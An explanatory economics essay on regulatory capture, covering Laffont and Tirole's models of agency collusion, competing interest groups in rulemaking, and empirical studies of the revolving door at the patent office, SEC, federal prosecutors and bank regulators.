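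The prediction of weak incentives also doesn't depend on paying agencies bounties, which few legislatures do. If Congress could pay the agency nothing extra, it would have to let an exposed firm keep as much rent as a hidden one, or the agency would stay silent. Congress would then choose the effort in the bottom row of the table, 0.769, and the firm would keep the 0.260 that would otherwise go to the agency.

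### Do governments use weaker contracts where capture threatens?

French cities offer a fairly direct test, because a single operator runs each city's public transport under either a cost-plus or a fixed-price contract with the local authority. In *Economic Efficiency and Political Capture in Public Service Contracts*, Gagnepain and Ivaldi (2017) model the authority's choice of contract as depending on both its wish for an efficient operator and its political agenda toward private interests. They find that cost-plus contracts cost society more than fixed-price ones but let the authority leave a rent to some individuals. When they count transfers to interest groups as part of welfare, the gap narrows.

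In Laffont and Tirole's model, a benevolent Congress weakens incentives to take rent away from a firm that might capture the agency. The French authority may instead choose a cost-plus contract because it benefits groups the authority favors. Such a contract leaves the operator's owners little information rent, but high costs can be income for other people, for example as wages. We therefore can't tell from the type of contract whether a city is guarding against capture or an interest group has already captured it.

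Latin American governments mostly did the opposite of what is optimal in the model. When they handed water and transport services to private firms in the 1990s, they usually chose a price cap, which fixes a maximum price for some years and lets the firm keep what it saves. Many of these contracts did not last. *Corruption and Concession Renegotiations* (Guasch and Straub, 2012) examined more than 300 of them, signed between 1989 and 2000, and found that corruption in a country was a significant determinant of renegotiation. *Renegotiation of Concession Contracts in Latin America* (Guasch, Laffont and Straub, 2002) had already modeled such renegotiations. A follow-up, *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America*, used 307 projects in five countries to study renegotiations that governments started. It confirmed that price caps were fragile and that it mattered whether a regulator was in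 place when the government awarded the contract.

These results suggest that strong incentives are hard to sustain where officials are corruptible. They don't show that governments foresee this and choose weaker incentives in advance. Price caps also expose a firm to economic shocks, which would lead it to renegotiate even under an honest government.

### Shutting the firm down

Congress can go further than a weak contract and refuse to let an inefficient firm operate. In the example, it would offer every firm the same terms, a cost of 1 and a fee of 0.5. An efficient firm would only just accept these terms. An inefficient firm would decline, because it would need an effort of 1.5, which its managers would make only for a fee of at least 1.125. An efficient firm now gains nothing by posing as inefficient, so it earns no rent and has nothing to hide, and Congress needs to pay the agency only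 its ordinary salary.

The drawback of shutdown is that society goes without the product half the time. Suppose the product is worth V to society, including the taxes its revenue saves. An inefficient firm working at the ideal effort requires 2 in cost and fee, or 2.6 with the burden of taxation. If nobody could influence the agency, Congress would prefer shutdown to the weak contract whenever V was below about 2.65. When λf is 0.25, the threshold rises to about 2.69. The threat of capture leads Congress to close some firms it would otherwise keep, though the range of V where this happens is narrow in this example.

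Laffont and Tirole measure an agency's discretion by how strongly regulatory decisions respond to its reports. Under shutdown, decisions don't respond at all, because Congress offers the same terms whatever the agency reports. This extreme reduction in discretion depends on there being only two types of firm. With more types, the agency could still help Congress distinguish among the firms it allows to operate.

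It is less clear that the weak contract reduces discretion. It lowers what an efficient firm stands to lose from a report, but it widens the gap between the effort demanded of an inefficient firm if the agency proves its type (1 unit) and if it doesn't (0.792). Laffont and Tirole's conclusion that agencies lose discretion applies to decisions that groups other than the firm try to influence, such as prices and pollution levels.

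Closing every inefficient firm is also harsher than necessary. Congress could offer only the efficient firm's terms by default, and let an inefficient firm operate without any rent if the agency proves that it is inefficient. The agency's report would then decide whether some firms survive, but a flat salary would still be enough because nobody gains by hiding the proof. Discretion is dangerous in this model only where the agency can help the firm by withholding evidence. With soft information this rule would fail, because firms would pay for a false report of inefficiency.

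### Why forbid an agency to pay the firm it regulates?

American regulators of electricity and telephone companies could set prices but could not give the companies public money. Such bans make no sense if Congress is benevolent. To explain them, Laffont and Tirole assume in their companion paper, *Regulatory Institutions* (1990), that "founding fathers" write a constitution or a statute without being able to foresee the details, and that they don't trust the officials who will carry it out.

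In this model, only the firm and the agency know the firm's fixed cost, which the firm pays however much it produces, and the agency can misstate it. If the law allows public payments to the firm, the price equals the cost of producing an extra unit (marginal-cost pricing), and taxpayers cover the rest. If the law forbids payments, the price has to cover all of the firm's costs (average-cost pricing). When the agency is honest, the ban does harm because the higher price makes people buy less, even though their purchases don't affect the fixed cost.

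If the agency is dishonest, the ban gives customers a reason to check its cost claims. Suppose the agency overstates the fixed cost as a favor to the firm. Under marginal-cost pricing, customers' bills stay the same and taxpayers, who are too dispersed to investigate, bear the loss. The agency therefore lies whenever the firm is efficient. Under average-cost pricing, the lie raises the price, so customers may investigate, find proof and ask a court to overturn the decision.

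Customers won't investigate every time the agency claims that costs are high. If they did, the agency would never lie, and there would be nothing to find. In equilibrium, the agency lies just often enough to make an investigation worth its cost. For example, if investigating costs customers a tenth of what they would gain by exposing a lie, one claim of high costs in ten must be false. Public funding for consumer groups makes investigation cheaper and so reduces lying, although for a given agency salary it doesn't lead to more investigations.

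Laffont and Tirole find that either system can be better. The ban is more attractive when customers can investigate cheaply, and it isn't worthwhile when there is little uncertainty about costs. In some cases an unregulated monopoly is better than both. They also find that the ban becomes more attractive as favors become harder to deliver, although one might expect it to matter most for agencies that are easy to influence. They don't put much weight on this result, which can reverse if public auditors also watch the agency or if the uncertainty concerns the cost of each extra unit.

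The model also assumes that customers are the only watchdogs. Laffont and Tirole are dissatisfied with this assumption, but they give a good reason why auditors and whistle-blowers are imperfect substitutes. A law can't easily specify in advance the right reward for each discovery. A reward large enough for exposing inflated prices would be far too large for exposing the purchase of the wrong pencils. Customers don't need a schedule of rewards, because a bigger lie costs them more money.

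### When the harm is an accident

Regulators of dangerous activities usually worry less about high prices than about firms taking too little care. Hiriart and Martimort (2012), in *How much discretion for risk regulators?*, study firms that can lower the chance of an accident by taking precautions that nobody else can verify. In their model, Congress delegates regulation to an agency that knows more than Congress about the potential harm but also favors the industry more. They conclude that Congress should give the agency full discretion when the firm is solvent, and only partial discretion when it isn't.

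Solvency matters because a firm that can't pay for the whole of an accident has less reason to prevent it. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 million accident from 20% to 10%. A firm that can pay for the whole accident saves $5 million a year on average by taking the precaution, so liability is incentive enough. A firm with only $4 million to lose saves $400,000 and won't take it. That firm would need to be $10 million worse off after an accident for the precaution to be worthwhile, so the government would have to add a $6 million bonus for every year without one. It would pay that bonus nine years in ten for a precaution that costs $1 million. An agency that favors the industry would probably be too generous with these bonuses, which gives Congress a reason to limit the agency's discretion.

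Large, wealthy firms have the most to offer an agency, but in Hiriart and Martimort's model their wealth also makes them easier to discipline, so they don't warrant the tightest limits on the agency. This assumes the firm will pay for the harm it causes, which is doubtful if courts can't trace the harm to the firm or if the damage exceeds what any company owns.

### What rigid rules throw away

Limits on discretion waste some of the expertise that governments create agencies to provide. Armstrong (1995), in *Delegation and Discretion*, weighs this loss against the risk that the agent is untrustworthy. A limit keeps an untrustworthy agent from following policies the principal dislikes, but it also keeps a trustworthy one from adopting some good policies. The principal should therefore allow less discretion as the risk of untrustworthiness rises. This is sensible, but the principal has to judge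 that risk, and the agencies that investigators have noticed least may not be the most honest.

Montagnes and Wolton reply that predictability is itself valuable. Firms may hold back investment if they don't know what an agency will require of them later. A fixed rule can therefore be better than delegating even to an unbiased agency, although the rule can't adapt to circumstances. They also find that, under some conditions, a policy maker does best by delegating to a biased agency. A legislature might therefore deliberately appoint regulators with a known bias, so bias alone would be poor evidence of capture.

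Other proposals try to keep the expertise while reducing the danger. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, would have one body inspect a risky firm before any accident and another investigate afterward. They show that this separation makes an investigation after an accident more likely and helps prevent capture. *Supervising Financial Regulators* (2016) considers local bank regulators who know more than their central supervisor about the benefits of extra lending but don't bear the full cost of defaults. It proposes rewarding a regulator that keeps lending low today with more freedom to allow higher lending later.

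A limit can also be temporary. *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) models an activity, such as burning fossil fuels, whose accumulated total may cross an unknown tipping point and create a continuing risk of catastrophe. Each year without a catastrophe is some evidence that the tipping point has not been crossed. New officials ignore this evidence when they take office, so they overestimate the chance that it has. Because caution would then offer little protection, they allow too much of the activity early on. A cap on early activity can correct this when the possible tipping point is very near or very far.

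Guillouet and Martimort expect independent agencies with long horizons to need such blunt caps less, because these agencies preserve what earlier officials learned. They expect more demand for simple early rules where turnover is high and people dispute the evidence. But the right rule depends on which way officials err, so whoever writes it has to know that in advance. If officials are too confident that the tipping point lies ahead, the right rule in the same model can be a minimum level of activity instead of a cap.

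## Which groups have influence when several compete?

In the models so far, only the firm tries to influence the agency. In most regulated industries, other groups, such as customers, unions and people who live near the plant, want something different from regulation. People often hope that the competing groups' influence will cancel out, leaving policy roughly as it would be if it served the public interest.

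In the model in Becker's *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983), more wasteful favors provoke more resistance, so opposing groups check each other best when a favor is very wasteful and its victims are organized. If the victims can't easily apply pressure, the waste alone won't stop the favor.

### When opposing lobbies cancel out

*Common agency* models, in which several groups bid for one policymaker's decisions, give the most precise version of the hopeful view. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston developed the approach in 1986, and Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman applied it to lobbying in 1994. Each group tells the policymaker how much it will pay for every possible decision. Lefebvre and Martimort (2019) explain in *When Olson Meets Dahl* that there is always an equilibrium in which these offers exactly match the groups' gains and losses. The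 policymaker then chooses whatever is best for himself and the organized groups taken together, and each group pays for the harm its influence does to him and the other groups.

For example, suppose a regulator can raise or lower a price. Each extra dollar on the price is worth $3 million to producers and costs consumers $3 million. Moving the price by x dollars from the level he thinks right costs the regulator the equivalent of x²/2 million dollars. If only the producers lobby, he raises the price by $3, and they pay him $4.5 million to make up for his loss. If consumers lobby too, the price stays at the level he thinks right, but each side still has to pay him $4.5 million to keep the other from moving it, so he collects $9 million.

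The lobbies cancel out here because both are fully organized and are fighting over a single decision. *Inside the West Wing* (Langtry 2022) models a government that handles many issues and gives way to some groups in return for help in defeating others. When it can't fight every group, it gives way to those whose demands do the least harm. Langtry's example is the Obama administration's health reform. The administration dropped a plan to allow imports of cheaper medicines, and the drug industry's association was willing to spend $150 million on advertisements for the reform.

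### A firm and its neighbors

In basic common agency models, the policymaker has full information. Laffont and Tirole included several groups in their own model, where the agency can hide what it knows from Congress, and found that the groups' pressures can add up instead of canceling out.

In their example, the firm's output q causes pollution damage D(q) to local residents, who neither buy the product nor pay the taxes that support it. The residents can offer the agency favors at a transfer cost of λr. When only the firm could offer favors, nobody would pay to hide proof that it was inefficient. The residents would. With that proof, Congress can demand the ideal effort, which lowers the cost of each unit, so it orders a larger output, q₁. Without proof it uses the weaker contract, each unit costs more, and it orders only q₀. Silence therefore means less pollution. To keep the agency honest,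 Congress now has to meet a second collusion-proof condition:

(1 + λr)(s₂ − s₀) ≥ D(q₁) − D(q₀)

Here s₂ is the agency's income when it proves that the firm is inefficient, and s₀ is still its income when it reports nothing. The residents don't care what the agency reports about an efficient firm, because that firm's output is the same either way.

Congress can pay the whole reward, or it can reduce the residents' stake by bringing q₁ and q₀ closer together, ordering less when it has proof and more when it doesn't. Effort lowers the cost of each unit, so it saves more when there are more units. Raising q₀ therefore also leads Congress to ask the firm for more effort when the agency has found nothing. An efficient firm's rent from posing as inefficient grows with that effort, so better organized environmentalists can make the polluter richer.

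Extending the earlier example, with λf at 0.25, shows this. Suppose each unit does $360,000 of damage and that, if the residents had no influence, Congress would order 1.10 units from an inefficient firm with proof and 1 unit without it. The agency's silence is then worth $36,000 to the residents. If λr is 1, the agency needs an extra reward of $18,000 to report honestly. With a straight-line demand curve that fits these figures, Congress does best to change the two outputs to 1.08 and 1.02, which cuts the extra reward to $10,800. The effort Congress asks for without proof rises from 0.792 to 0.812, and the efficient firm's rent rises from $271,000 to $281,000. The residents gain nothing, because the two outputs are equally likely and average pollution stays the same.

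The firm can also help the residents. When the firm can deliver favors more easily, Congress weakens the contract further and output falls. Laffont and Tirole call the two groups "objective accomplices" because both benefit when Congress is uninformed, even if they don't cooperate.

All this assumes that society can't do without the product. If Congress can shut down an inefficient firm, the residents' influence makes keeping it open less attractive, because doing so now requires a second reward and further distortions of output. Congress may then choose to shut inefficient firms down, which leaves even an efficient firm no rent. So a firm might gain as the residents who oppose it become better organized, and then lose its entire rent when they organize a little more.

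### Who gains from the agency's silence?

In this model, the only thing an agency can offer an interest group is to withhold information from Congress. However much a group is willing to pay, it can therefore influence the agency only if it benefits from Congress not knowing the truth.

The firm's customers want a large output, and learning more never leads Congress to order a smaller one. They therefore have no reason to pay the agency to hide what it knows, so they have no power of this kind even if they can organize easily. The agency might threaten to hide its proof unless they paid, but it would lose its reward if it carried out the threat. Laffont and Tirole allow one exception, an agency that can build a reputation for being tough.

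Environmentalists also lose their power if pollution doesn't depend on output. Suppose a factory's output is fixed, but it can install equipment to clean up its smoke, and only the firm knows how cheaply. If Congress learns that cleanup is cheap, it will demand more of it. Environmentalists want that, so they have no reason to want the agency to hide the information. With the same money and the same dislike of smoke, they can influence the agency when cutting pollution means cutting production, but not when it means installing better equipment.

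This power is narrow because it depends on the agency staying silent. An environmental group can also sue, campaign or persuade legislators, none of which requires that silence. The result also depends on hard evidence. Laffont and Tirole consider a case without it, in which one of a firm's two customer groups is slightly cheaper to serve, but only the firm and its customers know which. The firm can't prove its answer, so the group that costs more to serve may bribe the firm to lie and secure the lower price for that group. If the cost difference is small, Congress does best to charge both groups the same price. Customers do affect policy in this case, because they can gain from a false claim.

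In Laffont and Tirole's main model, better organized environmentalists always lower total welfare. They add in a footnote that organizing such groups may do good if the groups act as watchdogs, bringing information about the industry and checking on the agency. I would not treat this as a minor exception, since a group that wants the truth known has good reason to look for it.

### Why some watchdogs never form

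Watchdog groups need money, and each member would rather the others paid. Posner objected that this free-rider argument didn't say when a group becomes too large to act. Lefebvre and Martimort answer him with a model in which only the members know how much they care about a policy, so each can pay less by claiming to care less. They also assume that any member can veto the group's terms.

A very large group whose members have stakes spread evenly between $0 and $100 can't collect anything from them, because anyone can claim a stake of zero and one person's claim hardly changes what the group does. If the stakes run from $50 to $150 instead, nobody can credibly claim less than $50, and the group can collect about that much from each member. Large groups therefore fail because some members might not care at all, not simply because the groups are large. Industries may organize more easily than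 their customers because every producer has a stake in the product's price, while some customers barely use the product.

Free riding also makes a group's demands more moderate. A group has to let members keep some of their gain, or they won't admit how much they care. It therefore acts as if a member with a stake of α had a smaller one:

h(α) = α − (1 − F(α))/f(α)

F(α) is the share of people with stakes below α, and f(α) is the density of people at α. In the group with stakes from $50 to $150, a member's $120 stake counts as only $90.

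In that case, competition between lobbies no longer balances their interests. If the consumers in the pricing example lobby as though the price mattered half as much to them, the regulator raises the price by $1.50. He also collects about $5.6 million instead of $9 million, because he can't play the two sides off against each other as effectively.

### Who takes part in American rulemaking?

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone and consider them before issuing the final rule. Records of this process show whether opposing groups submitted comments. They can't reveal a secret deal, so they don't test whether groups that gain from an agency's silence have more power.

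In *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) collected all 264,709 comments on proposed rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. About 12% of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, compared with 3% of savings associations, 2% of credit unions and 0.2% of other non-profits. The last figure is probably weak evidence of inequality, since most charities have little to say about bank capital. The differences among lenders are better evidence. At assets of about $1 billion, a commercial bank had a predicted 29% chance of commenting, compared with 12% for a non-profit savings association. Within each type, wealthier organizations were also more likely to comment. For example, credit unions that commented had average assets of $675 million, compared with $183 million for those that didn't.

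The imbalance can be greater in private meetings. On the Volcker Rule, the part of Dodd-Frank that restricts banks' trading for their own profit, the Center for American Progress reports that regulators met financial institutions 351 times, trade associations 33 times and the industry's law firms 35 times. These were 93.1% of all meetings on the rule. The think tank also cites a study of air pollution rules in which industry sent 81% of the comments and public interest groups 4%.

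An industry can also contain competing groups. Small banks were exempt from a cap on debit card fees but feared that it would lower their own fees anyway, so their association asked the Federal Reserve to require separate rates for them. The Federal Reserve did not grant the request. Carpenter and colleagues found that, while writing the rule, officials met individually with several large banks but with no small ones.

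### Does taking part change the rules?

Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business commenters influenced final rules, and that they had more influence when they sent a larger share of the comments.

Carpenter and colleagues looked for ten-word phrases that appeared in a comment and the final rule but not in the proposal. Richer companies had more of their language adopted, apparently because they could afford more expert comments. Each legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more matching words in the final rule. Campaign donations explained little of the advantage. The measure is rough because agencies may repeat a commenter's words when discussing an argument, whether or not they accept it. Expert comments may also succeed because their arguments are correct.

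Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, come closer to testing whether opposing lobbies cancel out. They examined 1,526 rules that the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviewed just before publication, and compared the text before and after review. Groups lobbied the office on only 126 of them. Each additional meeting attended only by industry was associated with changes to another 2.3 percentage points of the text. The estimate for meetings attended only by public interest groups was larger, about 5 points, but too imprecise to rule out zero, so the results don't show that public interest groups matter less.

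Haeder and Yackee also expected rules to change less when both business and public interest groups lobbied, but they found no significant difference between those rules and rules on which only one type of group lobbied. Their data show how much a rule changed but not whom the change helped, and the lobbying may not have caused the change.

Other evidence suggests that public interest groups can be influential. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports that historians often credit advocacy groups with major policy changes, even though business groups are far more numerous. That evidence covers policy in general, and advocacy groups may have more influence in public fights over legislation than over the details of agency rules.

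A balanced list of commenters can still mislead officials if some commenters fund others. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) studied corporate grants to American non-profits that commented on federal rules between 2003 and 2016. According to Chicago Booth, a recent grant made a non-profit 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as its donor, and the two tended to use similar language. Bertrand and colleagues also found that an agency's discussion of its final rule was closer to a firm's comments when the firm's grantees had commented too. An official who sees a company and a charity agree may think they reached the same view independently.

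### Paying for the other side

Governments can try to correct the imbalance by paying outside groups (funded intervenors) to take part in regulatory cases, or by employing an official (a public advocate) to represent consumers. A public advocate doesn't have to collect money from consumers, so free riding isn't a problem. But the firm may want the advocate to stay silent as much as it wants the agency to.

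The theory suggests being careful about which groups to fund. In Laffont and Tirole's main model, funding a group that benefits from silence only makes honest reporting more expensive. Funding investigations is easier to defend because it pays for the watchdog's work. Lefebvre and Martimort find that the fixed costs of lobbying increase free riding and moderate a group's demands even when it manages to organize, so a grant that covers those costs could both help a group organize and make its demands bolder.

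The evidence for these remedies is mostly indirect. Carpenter and colleagues think that legal and technical help for poorer organizations may reduce the advantage of wealth, if expertise causes it, and that limits on campaign donations would do little at this stage. Maraam Dwidar, interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies respond more to coalitions of diverse organizations, which suggests that poorer groups could gain by commenting together. In *Policy-making as Power-building*, K. Sabeel Rahman argues that agencies offer surprising room to build up groups that can counter wealthy interests. None of these works compares similar rules made with and without a funded intervenor or a public advocate, a comparison a government would need before paying for either.

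## Do future jobs in the industry buy leniency?

Later jobs are the easiest favor on Laffont and Tirole's list to study, because most favors to officials leave no record, but anyone can find out where a former regulator now works. People call the movement of staff between an agency and the industry it regulates the **revolving door**. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) counts 495 former government officials among the 6,430 directors and executives of S&P 500 companies. Only 128 of them had joined companies in the sector they worked on in government, so the moves that worry critics most are a minority, at least at the top of large companies.

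Suppose an inspector hopes to work for one of the firms she inspects. If firms hire inspectors who were lenient with them, the job is a delayed payment, and she has reason to go easy on likely employers. Economists call this the rent-seeking or quid-pro-quo hypothesis. If firms hire for skill, she has reason to learn the rules thoroughly and enforce them hard enough for employers to notice. This is the human-capital or "schooling" hypothesis. Both can apply to the same inspector, who may be strict with every firm except the one she wants to join.

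### When an open door helps the public

*Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (Che 1995) gives three reasons why a government might tolerate the revolving door. First, skills that industry wants can make someone a better regulator. Second, a regulator may enforce aggressively to show firms how good she is. Third, even collusion can help, because a regulator who hopes to be rewarded for hiding evidence against a firm must first look for it.

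Suppose, in an invented example, that a regulator with no hope of a deal with firms investigates halfheartedly, finds violations at 20% of them and reports them all. Another regulator hopes for a deal, works harder and finds violations at 60% of firms. If half of her deals fall through, she reports violations at 30% of firms, and the government learns more than from the first regulator. If only a quarter fall through, she reports 15% and the government learns less. The argument depends on deals failing fairly often. Laffont and Tirole's model leaves this possibility out because it fixes the chance that an investigation succeeds.

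Salant (1995) studies investment by regulated firms in *Behind the Revolving Door*. A utility's managers will hesitate to build a power plant if regulators may later set prices too low to pay for it. Managers and regulators can cooperate if each side expects the other to reward it later, but cooperation collapses if they all leave office together, since nobody has a reason to cooperate at the end. Salant finds that staggered terms and a revolving door can improve the firm's performance. However, the trust that supports investment could also support a deal in which regulators overlook violations.

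### Why a firm might prefer a visible reward

A promise of a future job in exchange for leniency is unenforceable, so the regulator needs some reason to trust it. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) argue in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that regulators can trust such promises because hiring is public.

In their model, a firm repeatedly seeks approval for new products. Each approval is worth G to the firm, but with probability q the product is dangerous and would cause damage D, which is larger than G. A different expert at the agency examines each product. If the product is dangerous, the expert finds hard evidence. With probability η the expert cannot hide this evidence. Otherwise the expert can hide it at a personal cost of c. The expert then leaves the agency, and the firm can offer them a job.

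Suppose the firm lets it be known that anyone who reports no danger will earn m more than the market wage. Once it has its approval, it could save m by breaking the promise. But later experts would see this and report honestly, so the firm keeps its word only if

m ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)]·[q(1 − η)G − (1 − qη)m]

The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the firm puts on the next approval relative to the current one. The second bracket is the firm's average gain from each future round of collusion. It is the value of approvals it should not have received, minus the extra wages, which also go to experts who honestly found nothing. Solving for m gives the largest extra wage the firm can credibly promise:

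m = δq(1 − η)G/(1 − δqη)

De Chiara and Schwarz draw their graphs with G = 20, D = 30, q = 0.5, η = 0.8 and c = 0.5, where the monetary amounts can be read as millions of dollars. If δ is 0.9, the firm can credibly promise up to 2.81, far more than the 0.5 needed to make hiding evidence worthwhile. Capture fails only if δ is below about 0.23, as it might be for a firm that rarely deals with the agency.

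A secret bribe doesn't work this way, because the next expert can't see whether the firm paid the last one. The firm therefore gains nothing by paying, and the experts know it. A visible bribe would invite an investigation, whereas the firm can defend a hire in court by saying it chose the best candidate. The two sides also don't have to discuss a deal, since experts can see who got good jobs. Protecting whistleblowers therefore does little to stop this kind of capture.

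If a firm has another easy way to enforce a secret deal, it will prefer bribes to job offers. De Chiara and Schwarz suggest this may be why bribery is more common in poor countries and the revolving door in rich ones, though they don't test the idea.

### A ban that depends on the report

A blanket ban on industry jobs would stop this kind of capture but waste what former regulators could contribute to the industry. De Chiara and Schwarz propose a conditional ban that applies only to experts whose reports favored the firm. An expert who reports a danger may take any job, because that expert has clearly done the firm no favor.

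The table compares the policies, using the same numbers and a tax distortion λ of 0.3. The last policy is a bonus for evidence, like the agency's reward in Laffont and Tirole's model. In this example, the bonus has to be about 2.31 to outweigh the best job offer the firm can credibly make.

| Policy | Average welfare if an expert adds 0.5 to the firm's profit | Average welfare if an expert adds 2 |
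|---|---|---|
| Open door, no bonus (capture occurs) | 9.45 | 10.95 |
| Blanket ban | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Conditional ban | 10.25 | 11.00 |
| Open door with a bonus for evidence | 10.15 | 11.65 |

The conditional ban is always better than the blanket ban because experts who report a danger can still put their knowledge to use. If that knowledge is valuable enough, even tolerating capture is better than a blanket ban, although one product in ten is then both dangerous and approved.

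The conditional ban also gives experts a reason to look for evidence. But it shuts out honest experts who found nothing because there was nothing to find, which is half of them in this example. It can also discourage safety, since a firm that wants to hire an expert may take less care so that there is a danger to report. The ban also requires a clear line between favorable and unfavorable reports. A patent office either grants a patent or doesn't, but it is hard to say whether the fine a prosecutor obtained was harsh. De Chiara and Schwarz cite a US rule of this kind, which temporarily bars procurement officials from taking pay from a contractor if the contract was above a certain size.

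### Patent examiners favor the firms they later join

The strongest evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners often leave for law firms that file patent applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. The office assigns applications within each technical specialty roughly at random, so examiners can't pick easy cases from firms they like.

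Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, after accounting for how generous each examiner was in general and how successful each firm was. These patents also received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the examiners had lowered their standards.

Tabakovic and Wollmann's evidence suggests that patent examiners favored firms because they hoped to be hired, not simply because they liked the firms they later joined. The examiners also granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same ZIP code as their later employer, where they might plausibly have looked for work. Those who later left the patent office were more generous to firms near their old universities, while those who stayed were not. The favoritism also weakened in recessions, when firms hired fewer examiners, and personal liking is unlikely to vary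 with the job market.

This fits De Chiara and Schwarz's model well, since the largest law firms file thousands of applications and some advertise how many former examiners they employ. But Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that their results don't show explicit deals. Examiners might just avoid annoying firms they hope to join.

### The SEC's lawyers: tougher in court, but with fewer cases?

Findings on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American financial law, are more mixed. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them left for private law firms. If these lawyers had been lenient to attract employers, they should have won smaller damages, referred fewer cases for criminal prosecution and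 charged fewer chief executives.

The opposite was true of lawyers who joined firms that specialize in defending clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of specialization, rather than a typical one, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charging the chief executive. These firms may just hire the ablest lawyers. deHaan and colleagues doubt this because ability would make everyone who leaves for a good job look tough, and they found consistent toughness only among those who joined specialists. But specialists may be the best at recognizing ability, so the explanation remains possible. Either way, the departing lawyers were not generally lenient in the cases they fought.

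The study covers only what happens after the SEC files a case, so it can't detect a lawyer who persuades colleagues not to file. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao 2023) comes closer to measuring this. Federal law bars officials whose base pay reaches a threshold ($172,400 in 2021) from contacting their old agency on others' behalf for a year after they leave. The SEC was exempt until 2013. When the exemption ended, SEC attorneys above the threshold increased their enforcement activity compared with those below it. The rule had worsened their job prospects outside the agency, so the increase suggests that the hope of a good job had been holding them back.

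Both results may be right, since a lawyer could bring fewer cases but fight each one harder. The studies also differ in what they compare. DeHaan and colleagues compare lawyers who took different career paths. Kalmenovitz and colleagues examine how the same kind of lawyer behaves when she has less to gain from leaving, which is the better test of whether future jobs change behavior.

ProMarket adds a reason to doubt that the industry hires only for skill. SEC lawyers don't move to law firms that sue companies on behalf of shareholders, even though those firms do similar work to the SEC's and can be as lucrative as leading defense firms. Defense firms may be paying partly for contacts and inside knowledge of how the SEC decides whom to charge, though the lawyers may just prefer defense work.

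### Federal prosecutors

Miller and Curry (2026), in *From Prosecutor to Partner*, find more signs of leniency among federal prosecutors. They examined 1,588 corporate defendants and 1,053 prosecutors between 2001 and mid-2025, in districts in or near the largest American legal markets. A company had a 37% chance of avoiding both a guilty plea and a trial if its prosecutor later went into private practice, and a 30% chance otherwise.

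The difference in fines was larger when one of the country's 500 largest law firms defended the company. In these cases, prosecutors who later left for private practice obtained average fines of $49,000, compared with $147,000 for other prosecutors. They had a strong motive, since a prosecutor with ten years' experience earns at most about $190,000, while an equity partner at a top firm earns about $1.9 million.

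These estimates are less secure than those for patent examiners because prosecutors' offices don't assign cases at random. Miller and Curry try to correct for this with the few cases in which defendants under the same docket number received different outcomes. Future private lawyers were still 6 percentage points more lenient. But defendants in the same fraud case can differ greatly in guilt and cooperation. Miller and Curry also acknowledge that they can't tell whether prosecutors change their behavior to attract employers or were more lenient all along.

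### Bank regulators and senior officials

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used the online résumés of more than 35,000 current and former American bank regulators, about 10% of whom moved between regulation and industry each year (Cochrane 2014). They found that more people moved in both directions when regulators in a state were enforcing the rules intensely. If leniency earned jobs, more regulators should leave for industry when enforcement is lax. Lucca and colleagues therefore favor the schooling hypothesis, in which strict and complicated rules make regulators' knowledge more valuable to banks.

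That evidence is about labor markets, and we can infer little from it about how individual regulators behave. Banks under pressure may hire more former regulators because they need help, but some of those regulators may still have been lenient toward the bank they joined.

*Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) traces the whole careers of senior federal regulators. Those who moved between the public and private sectors issued more regulation, enforced it more strictly and managed more complex rules than those who didn't. This counts against the idea that people who move are generally soft on industry. It doesn't rule out favors to particular firms, and agencies may assign the hardest rules to people with private-sector experience.

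### Why do the findings differ?

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measures. Tabakovic and Wollmann compare how an examiner treats a later employer with how the same examiner treats everyone else. They point out that the SEC study and the studies of bank regulators and senior officials lack this comparison. An official can be strict in general and still favor a particular firm. De Chiara and Schwarz describe Kempf's research on analysts at Moody's, the credit rating company. The more accurate analysts were more likely to get jobs at the investment banks whose securities they rated, but so were those who were unusually optimistic about a particular bank's deals.

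The visibility of the work probably matters too. An SEC lawsuit is public, so giving in is risky for a lawyer and winning advertises their skill. A patent decision gets close attention mainly from the law firm that filed the application, whose name appears with the examiner's on the cover page. Supervisors have to approve junior examiners' decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann call this mostly a "rubber stamp." Large law firms also made a clear difference to fines but not to whether a company escaped a plea or trial, and Miller and Curry suggest this is because fines are more technical and attract less notice.

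How cases are assigned affects how easily officials can do favors and how easily researchers can detect them. Random assignment makes favoritism at the patent office easier to detect. Officials who help choose which cases to pursue can be lenient by dropping one. This is harder to detect at the SEC, which doesn't release data on people it investigated but never charged.

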